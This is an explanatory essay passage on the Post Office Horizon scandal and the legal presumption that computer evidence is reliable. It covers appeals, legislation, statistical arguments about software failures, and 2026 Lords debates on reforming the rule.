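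The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then referred a large group of convictions to the Court of Appeal. On 23 April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the court quashed 39 of them, including Misra's. It dismissed three appeals because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions. In the 39 successful appeals, it held that the defendants could not have had a fair trial, and that failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" (quoted in the CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*). The second ground is much rarer and means that the prosecutor behaved so badly that the case should never have come to court.

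Jo Hamilton, for whom the case is named, had run a village shop and post office in Hampshire. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. Its own investigator had reported that he could find no evidence of theft.

Appeals were slow, and many of those convicted never applied. The CCRC had sent 76 Post Office cases back to the courts by the time Parliament stepped in. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May, the day it became law, without a court reviewing each case. It covers offences of dishonesty allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by people working in branches that used Horizon, if the Post Office or the public prosecutors had brought the case. It excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, and prosecutions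 by the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers accepted that the Act would clear some people who had stolen. Scotland passed its own Act. Neither Act changed the law of evidence, so the presumption applied in Misra's case remains in force.

The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has so far published one volume of its report, in July 2025, on the harm to those affected and their compensation. In it, Williams concludes that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Fraser had thought the version now in use was far more robust than its predecessors. Williams is less sure of this than he was, and writes that the view may no longer be wholly justified, given what Fujitsu and serving postmasters have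 told him.

Sir Wyn Williams has yet to publish the volumes on the prosecutions and on who knew what. In July, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that five of them would appear together and that he was "still some months away" from finishing. He must first warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The police are focusing on 15 suspects, according to press reports of 30 November 2026.

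### Capture, the software before Horizon

Before Horizon, sub-postmasters also found unexplained shortfalls in Capture, an accounting program that the Post Office had designed itself and introduced in 1992 to replace handwritten accounts in smaller branches. The Capture cases matter for the argument about the presumption because some of the convictions date from when section 69 was still in force, before April 2000.

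Patricia Owen managed a branch near Canterbury. The Post Office alleged that she had manipulated Capture's accounts to inflate claims for pension payments, which she denied. In 1997 her solicitors commissioned a report on Capture from a computing consultancy, which identified several faults that a user would not necessarily notice. A jury convicted her of theft in June 1998. She died in 2003, and the CCRC referred her conviction to the Court of Appeal in October 2025 (CCRC, *Owen, Patricia*).

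Stephen Marston, a sub-postmaster in Bury, started using Capture in 1996 under pressure from an area manager, and soon had shortfalls of £5,000 to £10,000. He assumed he was making mistakes. He used about £23,000 of savings to cover the losses, then began to inflate his cash figures. He pleaded guilty on advice that doing so could keep him out of prison. When the CCRC referred his case in 2026, it relied on the 1997 report and on a later government-commissioned investigation by the consultancy Kroll, which found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls. By then the CCRC had received 37 applications about pre-Horizon convictions, had turned down eight and was still reviewing 25.

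The Post Office is contesting both appeals, according to Sky News' *Post Office to oppose second Capture scandal case at Court of Appeal*. At a timetabling hearing in 2026, one judge thought the court probably could not hear them before 2027, according to Post Office Scandal's *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing*. The CCRC referred a third Capture conviction in November 2026, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* page.

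### Was it the presumption or the withheld evidence?

Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented Misra and two others pro bono in the 2021 appeals, argues in *Computer Weekly* that the presumption is likely to have caused widespread miscarriages of justice, and that the Post Office cases are probably a small part of them. The magazine's own article, *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*, also blames the presumption, because the Post Office no longer had to prove that its computer was working when a shortfall arose. Convictions averaged six a year in the 1990s before Horizon. The magazine puts the increase afterwards at 766%, which would mean about 52 a year.

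The sharp increase in prosecutions does not show that the presumption caused it. Horizon reached the branches at almost the same time as section 69 was repealed, and a program that reports false shortfalls in thousands of branches will lead to more prosecutions under any rule of evidence. To attribute the rise to the presumption, one would need to know how many of those prosecutions would have failed under section 69.

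Section 69 probably would not have stopped Misra's prosecution had it still been in force. Rather than rely on the presumption alone, the prosecution called Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had examined a year of logs, and he testified that he had found no sign of the known fault. After *Shephard*, a store detective who knew the tills could satisfy section 69, so it is hard to believe that Jenkins could not have.

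Fujitsu would also evidently have signed certificates if the law had still required them. Its witness statements about Horizon data included a standard paragraph saying that the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information. This is the language of section 69, and Fujitsu staff kept using it long after the repeal. Andrew Dunks, the other Fujitsu witness at Misra's trial, included it in a statement for the civil case in 2019. Fraser found that Dunks had tried to mislead him by denying that Fujitsu had a "party line" for such statements.

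Even with the presumption in place, most of the defendants who contested their cases would probably have avoided conviction if the Post Office had disclosed what it and Fujitsu knew. The Known Error Log and an admission about remote access would have given a defendant plenty of evidence that Horizon may not have been working. The Law Commission's view was that it could "take very little" to rebut the presumption. On that view, the prosecution would then have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reliable, which it could hardly have done for a system that was "not remotely robust".

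The Court of Appeal broadly took this view, since it quashed the convictions because of failures of investigation and disclosure, not because of the rule. Tatford sees it similarly. In his oral evidence to the inquiry, he said he had led "a difficult disclosure exercise that failed" and wondered whether the prosecution should have had an independent expert.

The Capture cases offer some support too. If Owen's conviction is unsafe, section 69 did not prevent a wrongful conviction based on the output of faulty Post Office software. But the Court of Appeal has not yet decided that, and the CCRC's published summary doesn't describe how the trial court applied section 69. The prosecution may have produced a perfunctory certificate, or nobody may have raised section 69 at all.

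The presumption made it easier to withhold the evidence, so the two explanations are not rivals. Under section 69 as Parliament wrote it, the Post Office would have needed somebody to vouch for Horizon in every contested case, and the defence could have cross-examined that person about past faults before the jury saw any figures. Under the presumption, the Post Office had no such need to ask Fujitsu anything unless the defendant first raised a doubt, and to do that convincingly the defendant needed Fujitsu's records. Jenkins's email to Singh and the hearing of 7 May 2010 both show the difficulty. Jenkins, the engineer, treated a complaint about Horizon as opportunism, and the judge thought that spending 42 hours examining the central system would waste money. Both started by assuming that the computer was right, although neither was applying a rule of evidence.

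The Court of Appeal described this in *Hamilton* without blaming the presumption. It said that by representing Horizon as reliable and refusing to consider anything else, the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". The Post Office had treated a shortfall in the accounts as a definite loss and left the accused to prove that there had been none. The law never allowed that, since the presumption concerns only whether the computer worked. The Post Office applied an institutional presumption far stronger than the legal one, and did so from the first telephone call a sub-postmaster made about a shortfall.

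The two explanations also fit different groups of defendants. Withheld evidence explains Misra's conviction well, because she fought her case with an expert and lost because he had so little to work with. It is a weaker explanation for defendants like Hamilton, who pleaded guilty. Prosecutors owe some disclosure before a plea, but a defendant who pleads early has usually seen little of the case against her and tested none of it. Her decision depends on what her lawyer thinks would happen at trial. The presumption could have mattered a good deal there, because a lawyer who knows the court will presume the computer was working, and who has no evidence that it wasn't, has reason to advise a deal. A duty to prove reliability might have changed that advice, but Marston pleaded guilty while section 69 imposed such a duty, because he too believed the software.

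## Whether the presumption is justified

The Law Commission believed in 1997 that the presumption would work fairly, and ministers from both main parties have resisted changing it since the Horizon convictions came to light. The latest is Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, who opposed its abolition in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026, in a debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). The case for the presumption has four premises:

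1. Computers rarely fail.
2. When a computer does fail, it usually shows.
3. A party with a real doubt about a computer can produce evidence of it.
4. Requiring proof in every case would cost too much.

If computer failures are rare and mostly visible, few false records will reach a court, and anyone harmed by one can challenge it. Requiring proof of reliability for every record would then be expensive and would catch few errors.

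### Do computers rarely fail?

Critics often answer the first premise by counting the faults in software. Ladkin and colleagues cite data on more than 8,000 programs by industrial developers, who introduced about 120 faults per thousand lines of code. Even the best 1% of developers introduced 11 per thousand. Testing removes many of these, but they quote another estimate that commercial software still has around 30 faults per thousand lines. At that rate, an accounting system of a million lines would contain about 30,000 faults.

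But a fault is only a mistake in the program. A failure is an occasion when the program does the wrong thing, and many faults almost never cause a failure. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of fault records from thousands of IBM computers around the world. In the nine products he compared, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running, or less often. Software can therefore contain many faults and still get nearly everything right, so this objection does not refute the first premise.

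The presumption is harder to justify when many machines are in use. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years on one machine will cause, on average, two failures a year across 10,000 machines. Whether those failures matter depends on what else, besides the fault, could have produced the same record.

In an example with invented numbers, a company has 10,000 branches that each make 100,000 transactions a year, or a billion in all. One transaction in 50 million creates a false shortfall, so there are 20 false shortfalls a year. Staff also commit 20 thefts a year, each of which creates a real shortfall, so half of the 40 shortfalls are false. If an auditor finds a shortfall, the branch manager denies theft and there is no other evidence, there is a 50% chance that no money is missing, even though the system gets 99.999998% of transactions right.

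A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that the system has a one in 50 million chance of getting any one transaction wrong. But the jury needs to know how likely a given shortfall is to be false. The company's correct transactions have no bearing on that, because nobody is prosecuted over them. If there are N transactions, a failure rate of p and T thefts, the share of shortfalls that come from theft is T / (T + Np). Here Np is 20. The table shows how that share changes with the number of thefts when the software stays the same.

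| Thefts a year | False shortfalls a year | Share of shortfalls that are thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 9% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 200 | 20 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 99% |

With 200 thefts, a shortfall would be good enough evidence for a civil claim, but one accused manager in 11 would be innocent. For 99% of accused managers to be guilty, there would have to be one theft a year for every five branches. A shortfall is therefore weaker evidence of theft when staff are more honest.

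The example leaves out honest mistakes, such as miscounted cash, which would make theft less likely in every row. It also assumes that thieves dispute shortfalls as often as innocent people do. If thieves more often confess or pay the money back, a larger share of the disputed shortfalls will be false than the table shows. On the other hand, the company may correct some false shortfalls before it accuses anyone.

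Ladkin and colleagues describe a similar calculation. If either the software or a human operator must have caused an event, and earlier cases show how often each was at fault, a statistician can estimate which caused this one. That requires a set of past cases whose cause both sides accept, which an organisation will never collect if it treats every shortfall as a loss caused by the branch.

A defender of the presumption can reply that a court presumes only that the computer was working, and must still be sure of the theft. Other evidence can also change the odds. If the manager made an unexplained bank deposit the same week, and such a deposit is ten times as likely if she stole the money as if she did not, the even bet becomes ten to one. But in a case that rests on the shortfall, a court that presumes the computer was working rules out the 20 false shortfalls before it weighs anything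 else, so only human explanations remain.

The presumption is much easier to justify for records that nobody has singled out as odd. If a court needs to know when a customer bought a kettle, the till's record describes one of a billion ordinary transactions and is almost certainly right.

### Do failures usually show?

Ladkin and colleagues were surprised that Tapper, on whom the Law Commission relied, could think even in 1991 that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by bad data. They suspect he had office systems in mind.

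Mechanical devices often fail visibly because their parts wear out or break. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults get in when somebody writes or changes the program, and they stay until somebody removes them. A fault has no effect until a particular combination of inputs and conditions triggers it. For example, a till that double-counts a sale when the network drops out might add up correctly all morning, go wrong once in the afternoon and then work correctly again. An engineer who tests it the next day on a working network will find nothing wrong, and the incorrect total on the printout will look just like a correct one.

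The same conditions will also trigger the fault again, so a branch with a poor connection may have one false shortfall after another while its neighbours have none. In the illustrative example, the 20 false shortfalls might all occur at three or four branches. An investigator would probably see a run of losses in one place as a sign of a dishonest manager, though a software fault would produce the same pattern.

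Ladkin and colleagues give several examples of faults that were hard to detect. Intel's Pentium processor had a design fault that made some of its arithmetic slightly wrong. The mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed it because a new machine gave slightly different results from his older ones. Intel already knew, but apparently none of the chip's many other users had noticed. In another case, drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated unintentionally. NASA specialists spent several person-years looking for a software fault that could cause this and found none. Michael Barr, an expert witness in a lawsuit, then found one after about three person-years of work, though Toyota disputes that it caused the incidents.

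The third example is a criminal case in Cardiff, *R v Cahill; R v Pugh*. Prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records in 2012, because the records did not match data from a computer system that logged their use of a handheld device. The computer data was corrupt, and the trial collapsed three years after the alleged offences, when one of the manufacturer's technicians admitted what had caused the discrepancies.

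These cases prove that serious failures can go unnoticed, even by experts who are looking for them, but they do not show how often that happens. Ladkin and colleagues say that, in their opinion, inaccurate computer evidence is at least as likely to come from software errors as from bad data. Defenders of the presumption have no figures either. In 2020, Mason complained on the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies blog that the Law Commission had produced no evidence that computers are reliable. A fair count would be hard to make because errors that nobody notices are missing from the records.

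The second premise is reasonable for some machines. Ladkin and colleagues accept that speedometers, traffic lights and breath-testing machines may mostly fail in ways that people can recognise, at least on inspection. The presumption came from road traffic cases involving these devices. A laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample, and independent agencies generally inspect the safety mechanisms in traffic lights. Large accounting systems rarely undergo comparable checks.

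Whether the presumption is justified also depends on what the computer produced. Ladkin and colleagues contrast a long, coherent chain of emails with a single figure calculated in a spreadsheet. It is hard to think of a software error that would produce a sensible conversation between two people, whereas an error in a formula just produces a different number.

### What a clean record can prove

A company might answer that its system has run for years without trouble. Statisticians have a simple rule for judging how reliable such a record shows a system to be. If a system has a chance p of failing on each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, n trials without a failure would happen less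 than one time in 20.

If a till gets 3,000 test sales right, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 1,000. A shop that makes 3,000 sales a week could still get three wrong every week. Engineers use this kind of reasoning to decide whether to trust existing software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an annex to the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists how many failure-free demands or hours of operation such software needs, though the annex is not mandatory.

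To show that false shortfalls occur in no more than one transaction in 50 million, the company in the example would need 150 million transactions without one. At a billion a year, its branches would get through that many in about eight weeks, which makes the test look easy to pass. But the rule depends on several assumptions:

- Each trial has the same chance of failure, and one result does not affect another.
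- The trials resemble the use in dispute. Test sales on a stable network reveal nothing about a fault that appears when the network drops out.
- The software and its surroundings stay the same. An update may bring in a new fault, so strictly the count starts again.
- Somebody notices every failure.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy in ordinary business. To know that 150 million transactions were right, someone would have to compare them with what happened in the branches. Usually a company knows only that it has recorded no software errors. If it blames staff for every shortfall, it will record false shortfalls caused by software errors as thefts, and the software will appear to have made no errors.

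Even if checking catches every failure, a period without one is only limited evidence that a program will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who has no prior view of a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

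Their main concern was systems such as aircraft controls, which are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no other evidence would need to watch a program run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of running for another billion. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years.

A developer's good reputation adds less confidence in its next system than one might expect. If a method has produced five successful systems out of five, and the observer started with no view of the method, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next system a six in seven chance of success. They think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new system is similar to the old ones.

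A till does not have to be as dependable as an aircraft, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can support more modest claims. Bishop agrees in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can put a limit on the failure rate, though not one low enough for systems such as avionics. But an accounting system used in 10,000 branches needs a very low failure rate if courts are to convict people on its figures alone. In the example, one error in 50 million was too many. Even if the company checked a full year's billion transactions and found no error, the 3/n rule would still allow for up to about three false shortfalls in the next year. Three would be few compared with 200 thefts a year, but they would outnumber the thefts if there were only two.

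Ladkin and colleagues go further and say that no court should presume that software did not cause a particular failure, even if the software has been very reliable. This is stronger than the arithmetic supports. If thefts outnumber false shortfalls by a thousand to one, it is sensible to suspect theft first. But it is a mistake to infer that a particular shortfall is real from the system's reliability without also considering how common theft is.

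### Can the defendant produce evidence?

The third premise is supposed to take care of the errors that remain. The cashier whose till double-counted a £200 sale would need the following to show what happened:

| What she needs | What it could show | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The till's transaction and network logs | Two identical sales recorded during an outage | The shop or its supplier |
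| The supplier's error log | Other shops reporting double-counted sales | The supplier |
| Change records | Which version of the software the till was running, and what later updates fixed | The supplier |
| An expert | What the records mean, and whether the fault could explain the £200 | Nobody, until she finds the money to pay one |

Ladkin and colleagues think most of these records should normally be easy to find, because any professional support team keeps a log of reported errors and international security standards require logs of system events. This is good evidence for the third premise if the supplier is the one who doubts the computer, but the cashier has no right to inspect the supplier's log on demand. They also observe that a badly engineered system may keep poor records of its own behaviour, in which case the defendants with the best reason to doubt a computer could have the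 least evidence to support their doubts.

Experts are expensive, and some faults take a long time to find. Barr needed about three person-years to find Toyota's, whereas the judge in Seema Misra's case had balked at 42 hours.

The reply is that a defendant only has to point to a reason for doubt, not find the fault. Ladkin and colleagues explain that if the software has failed in a similar way before, that is a reason to think it may have done so again, even without direct evidence of a failure on the day. So it might be enough for the cashier to show that other tills of the same model had counted sales twice.

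But the earlier failures are recorded in the supplier's log. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in the March debate how someone could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. Levitt answered that the burden of proof would "sort that out", because it moves to the prosecution once the defendant raises "a real issue". That does not explain how a defendant without access to the system could raise one.

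A court could order disclosure, but Mason wrote that judges often refuse to do so when computer evidence is in dispute. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords about June Tooby, a sub-postmistress in County Durham who used the Capture software and represented herself in court. He said that when she explained why she thought the computer was wrong, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). Neither man gave figures, so it is unclear how often judges do either.

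Even full disclosure would not help everyone, because the first person harmed by a new software fault will find no earlier reports of it in the log.

It would often make sense to put the burden on whoever can get the records most easily. In the Post Office cases that was the prosecutor, which had a contract with Fujitsu. In an ordinary shoplifting case, though, the police may know no more about the shop's till than the defendant does. Sometimes neither side can get access to the system.

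### Would proof in every case cost too much?

Ministers rely most on the argument that changing the presumption could hinder prosecutions and delay courts. In February 2026 Kidron read out statements by two former ministers, which Parallel Parliament reprints. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, had said in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Jones, from Labour, had warned in December 2024 of unnecessary delays in every type of court proceeding.

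Levitt made the argument in more detail on 10 March. She said that the prosecution relies on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases, and that most of this evidence is uncontroversial, such as CCTV footage or notes from an accident and emergency department. If the presumption were removed, she argued, the legal maxim "he who asserts must prove" would require the prosecution to prove that every device was reliable. She said she knew from having been a defence lawyer that the defence would insist on this proof.

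Her most difficult example was rape and domestic abuse cases in which the prosecution relies on social media messages between the defendant and the complainant. Most of the platforms are based abroad, and British police and prosecutors cannot compel them to state that their computers were working. If proof were required, some cases would take longer and others might never reach court. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, has similar worries. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case.

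Some critics would not require proof in every case. Ladkin and colleagues think that section 69, taken literally, was impractical, because nobody can prove that every operation of software as complex as Horizon is correct. They object that the law then stopped requiring any proof at all.

Their allies in Parliament add that a court need not require proof of evidence that nobody disputes. The amendment Levitt opposed, from her fellow Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, would have admitted unchallenged computer evidence without proof. Under that rule, the extra work would come from cases in which somebody challenges the computer evidence. The 90% figure would be a poor guide to the amount of extra work because it counts every case that includes any computer evidence. Levitt did not estimate how many cases would involve a challenge.

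However, she gave a reason to expect many of them. A defendant with a weak case has little to lose by making the prosecution prove that a computer worked, and may gain if the witness is unavailable or the delay wears the complainant down. Judges complained of such tactics while section 69 was in force. But the courts kept functioning, and after *Shephard* the prosecution could usually meet the requirement easily. That experience may be a poor guide to today, since prosecutors now use far more computer evidence.

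Courts could discourage pointless challenges by requiring the defendant to give a reason first. Chakrabarti's amendment had a filter of this kind, for evidence that the court thinks nobody could reasonably challenge. But such a filter imposes something close to an evidential burden, as the presumption already does. In practice, people would then disagree about how good the reason must be and how much of the other side's records the defendant can see before giving it.

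The foreign platforms are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the prosecution can prove that messages are genuine without a statement from the platform. For instance, the same conversation may be on both people's phones, or the complainant may confirm it. A long exchange that makes sense to both of them is also the kind of record a software error is least likely to produce.

Levitt's point is stronger when the platform has calculated something, such as a user's location. If neither side can test the calculation, one of them has to bear the risk that it is wrong. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government's call for evidence, argued that the current rule undermines the presumption of innocence, which suggests that the prosecution should bear that risk. Levitt would reply that this harms complainants, and that justice for one group of victims should not mean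 denying it to another.

Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, looked abroad for evidence of the burden that requiring proof of reliability would place on courts. Citing a letter from Levitt, he told the Lords that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said these countries' criminal courts have not ground to a halt. Levitt replied that the comparisons needed more work. She was right, because a sentence about each country does not show how often its courts enforce the rule or how much of a burden that is.

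Kidron drew the opposite conclusion from the ministers. If computer evidence is so pervasive, she asked, how can it be allowed "to remain above the law"? As computer evidence becomes more common, requiring unnecessary proof would waste time in more trials, and a bad presumption could lead courts to convict more innocent people.

Levitt proposed new court rules, with better disclosure, for cases in which computer-generated evidence could determine an issue. The rules would apply to a prosecution that rests on a disputed shortfall, but not to one in which nobody questions the hospital's notes.

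## What could replace the presumption

In February and March 2026, the House of Lords debated two amendments that would have abolished the presumption of reliability. Academics, lawyers' bodies and the government have suggested other reforms. Two exhibits from the cashier's imaginary trial for theft show how the proposals differ. The first is the till report, which wrongly shows a £200 shortfall because the till counted a sale twice. The cashier disputes the report but doesn't know about the fault. The second is a text message she sent a colleague that evening, saying that the drawer was short. She agrees that she sent it and that the prosecution has quoted it correctly.

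| Rule | Disputed till report | Undisputed text message |
|---|---|---|
| The present presumption | The prosecution need not prove that the till was working unless she points to evidence that it may not have been | No proof needed |
| Section 69, restored | The prosecution must prove that the till was working before the jury sees the report | The same proof needed for the phone, unless the defence makes a formal admission |
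| Amendment 21 | If her challenge is a reasonable one, the court must be "reasonably satisfied" that the report is reliable | Admissible because nobody challenges it |
| Two-stage disclosure | She receives records of the till's known faults without having to name one first | No reason to ask for records |
| Signed assurances | Somebody must vouch for the till | Somebody must vouch for the phone, unless messages are exempt |
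| The government's proposed court rules | The presumption stays, with extra safeguards and disclosure because the report could decide the case | Probably nothing extra |

### Bringing back section 69

Baroness Chakrabarti's first attempt was Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill, which would have reinstated section 69 of PACE and repealed the provision that abolished it. According to its explanatory note, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability" of the hardware and software they relied on.

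The prosecution would then need a certificate or a witness for the till. But the courts would probably revive their old rulings along with the section, including *Shephard*, which let a store detective vouch for the tills. The cashier's supervisor could truthfully say that the till had given no trouble, since it adds up correctly except when the network drops out. Unlike under the presumption, the cashier would have somebody to cross-examine about outages and software updates, but this would not help her much if the supervisor had never seen the supplier's error log.

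Section 69 did contain a power that could have helped her. BCS's *Law relating to computer generated evidence* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the professional body for computing, reproduces the text. Under it, rules of court could require a party to provide specified information about a statement produced by a computer, in a specified form and at a specified time. Such rules could have made the prosecution serve the till's fault records with the certificate. Amendment 61 would have restored the power without obliging anyone to use it.

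The text message shows the main drawback. Section 69 applied to any statement in a document produced by a computer, and the Ministry of Justice thinks a court could now read this to include text messages, email chains and social media posts. The prosecution would need evidence that the phone was working, although nobody doubts it. The defence could formally admit the message's contents, but it would not have to. Section 69 also bound both sides, so the cashier would have to prove that her own phone was working if she wanted to use the message.

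Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the debate and asked Baroness Levitt, the minister, to find a solution before the bill's next stage in the Lords.

### Admitting what nobody challenges

On 10 March Chakrabarti returned with Amendment 21, backed by Lord Arbuthnot, Baroness Kidron and Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice. It removed the presumption and made computer evidence admissible in any of three situations:

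- nobody challenges it;
- the court thinks that nobody could reasonably challenge it;
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

Rules of court would have to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence, and specify what a court should consider in judging its reliability and weight.

Levitt objected that the amendment would "still capture routine material", such as body-worn video or a single message downloaded from a phone (Parallel Parliament). The amendment would have covered such material, but it would have required proof only if somebody raised a challenge that the court thought could be reasonable.

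What happens to the till report depends on what counts as a reasonable challenge. The cashier can say only that she did not take the money, so the till must be wrong. If the court requires evidence of a fault, she is no better off than under the presumption. If her denial is enough, because the case rests on a figure that a program calculated, the prosecution has to show that the report is reliable. The amendment left the definition of a reasonable challenge to rules that nobody had yet written.

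A defendant who already had evidence of a fault might have done worse under Amendment 21 than she would now. Under the present rule, once she displaces the presumption, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working. Amendment 21 required only that the court be "reasonably satisfied" that the evidence was reliable. The jury would still have had to be sure of the theft, but it would have seen the £200 figure in cases where a judge applying the present rule strictly might exclude it.

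The wording is also imprecise about what a party must challenge. Suppose the cashier accepts that the message came from her phone but says her brother typed it. She is disputing the evidence but not the reliability of any computer, so it would make little sense for the prosecution to prove that the phone worked.

Kidron had proposed much the same three tests in late 2024, in an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Her version also listed matters a court could consider, such as the system's security and any assessment by a regulator. The list would have given judges more to base their decisions on, but a secure system that a regulator has approved can still count a sale twice. According to Computer Weekly, Baroness Jones replied for the government that it was "actively considering this matter" and would announce its next steps in the new year. The Ministry of Justice opened its call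 for evidence on 21 January 2025.

### Disclosure before there is any doubt

The Ministry had already received a detailed proposal. In 2020 it asked the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists for recommendations, which IALS announced that December (IALS, 2020). The published paper, *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie et al., 2021), sets out a two-stage process for disclosing records about a computer.

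The proposal tries to solve a circular problem, in which a challenger needs the records to show why she should see them. If she asks for everything instead, the court is likely to call it a "fishing expedition" and refuse. Marshall and his co-authors consider it "plainly unsafe and unsatisfactory" to make her first identify the issue that the records bear on. Under their scheme, the party relying on the computer would first disclose the kinds of records kept for any well-run system, such as a log of known errors. If those records revealed problems, a second stage would involve further disclosure.

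This would help the cashier more than restoring section 69. If other shops have reported tills that counted sales twice after an outage, her lawyer would find out without having to guess that the fault existed. She would then have the evidence she needs to displace the presumption, so the proposal could help her even if Parliament kept the presumption.

The volume of records could be a problem, however. In the *Bates* litigation, the Post Office disclosed 218,000 incident records two weeks before the sides were due to exchange expert reports. The sub-postmasters had experts and a large legal team, but the cashier's solicitor could not get through a hundredth of that. Marshall and colleagues favour a collaborative approach. They quote a guide from the European Court of Human Rights, under which the defence should have a chance to help set the criteria for what might be relevant when the prosecution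 holds a mass of electronic data. The cashier's solicitor could then ask for reports of duplicated sales on that model of till, perhaps a few dozen documents.

The records may also belong to someone else. Fujitsu's contract obliged it to supply the Post Office with the full audit data for a branch, including a record of every keystroke. The Post Office often seems not to have asked for this data, possibly because Fujitsu charged for it. Fraser held that cost did not justify failing to obtain important evidence. But police investigating a theft from a corner shop have no contract with the company that wrote the till's software. A duty of disclosure would therefore need either a power to obtain the supplier's records or a consequence for the prosecution if nobody could get them.

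A disclosure rule also needs a means of enforcement. Before the Post Office disclosed the Known Error Log, its solicitors questioned whether the log existed, and the Post Office later argued that it had no power to disclose the log. Overcoming that resistance took litigation that cost tens of millions of pounds. If the presumption lapsed when a party failed to disclose the records, that party would at least have a reason to comply.

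### Asking somebody to vouch for the computer

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has suggested a system of assurances about the reliability of computer evidence. In its response to the Ministry of Justice, the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives suggested using expert evidence and statements of truth, which are signed declarations that the person making a statement believes it. The Institute expects practice to settle once the presumption has gone.

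An assurance is only as reliable as the signatory's knowledge. For years, Fujitsu staff kept signing a standard paragraph saying that Horizon was working properly, and the shop's supervisor would sign one about the till in good faith. Someone who lies in a declaration of belief can be punished, but the declaration won't reveal a fault that an honest signatory has never heard of.

Assurances would be more useful if the people giving them had to answer specific questions. For the till, the questions might cover which version of the software was running that evening, whether the supplier keeps a log of reported errors, who searched it for errors affecting totals, and what they found. The supervisor could not answer them, so the shop would have to ask the supplier. The answers would fit on a page or two, which a solicitor could read before advising the cashier on her plea. If an answer looked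 evasive, the solicitor would know which records to request.

Phone manufacturers are unlikely to answer such questions about a single text message, and there is no need for them to. A general rule requiring assurances would therefore need exemptions for some kinds of computer evidence.

### Evidence generated by software, or only captured

The Ministry's call for evidence suggested that any reform should cover evidence "generated by software", including AI and algorithms, but not evidence "merely captured or recorded by a device". It gave examples of each.

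| Reform would cover | Reform would leave out |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Automated detection of fraud or plagiarism | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports based on records that people enter, such as a hospital's handheld devices | Breathalyser readouts |
| | Mobile phone extraction reports |

The distinction works for the cashier's two exhibits, because the till calculated its total while the phone stored words she had typed. The distinction also exempts the conversations between defendants and complainants that worry Levitt, whether or not anyone challenges them. But two of the Ministry's examples seem to be on the wrong side of it.

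A breath-testing machine takes a physical measurement of the driver's breath, and its program calculates an alcohol concentration from that, rather than recording a number that already existed. If "generated by software" has its ordinary meaning, the readout is generated. The Ministry does not explain why it would leave breath tests out, but it mentions that courts deal with many driving offences and that reform must not stop the courts functioning. There is a reasonable argument for an exemption, since the devices need official approval and a blood sample can check the result, but this supports exempting machines that have been independently tested. Such an exemption would stop protecting a device if the testing lapsed, whereas classing the readout as "captured" would protect it regardless.

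Phone extraction reports are harder to classify because they mix captured and calculated information. The software has to find data in the phone's memory, work out which parts belong to which message, convert stored times into local ones and match numbers to names. It may also reconstruct messages the user deleted. In the cashier's example, the software captures the words of the message but calculates the time printed next to it.

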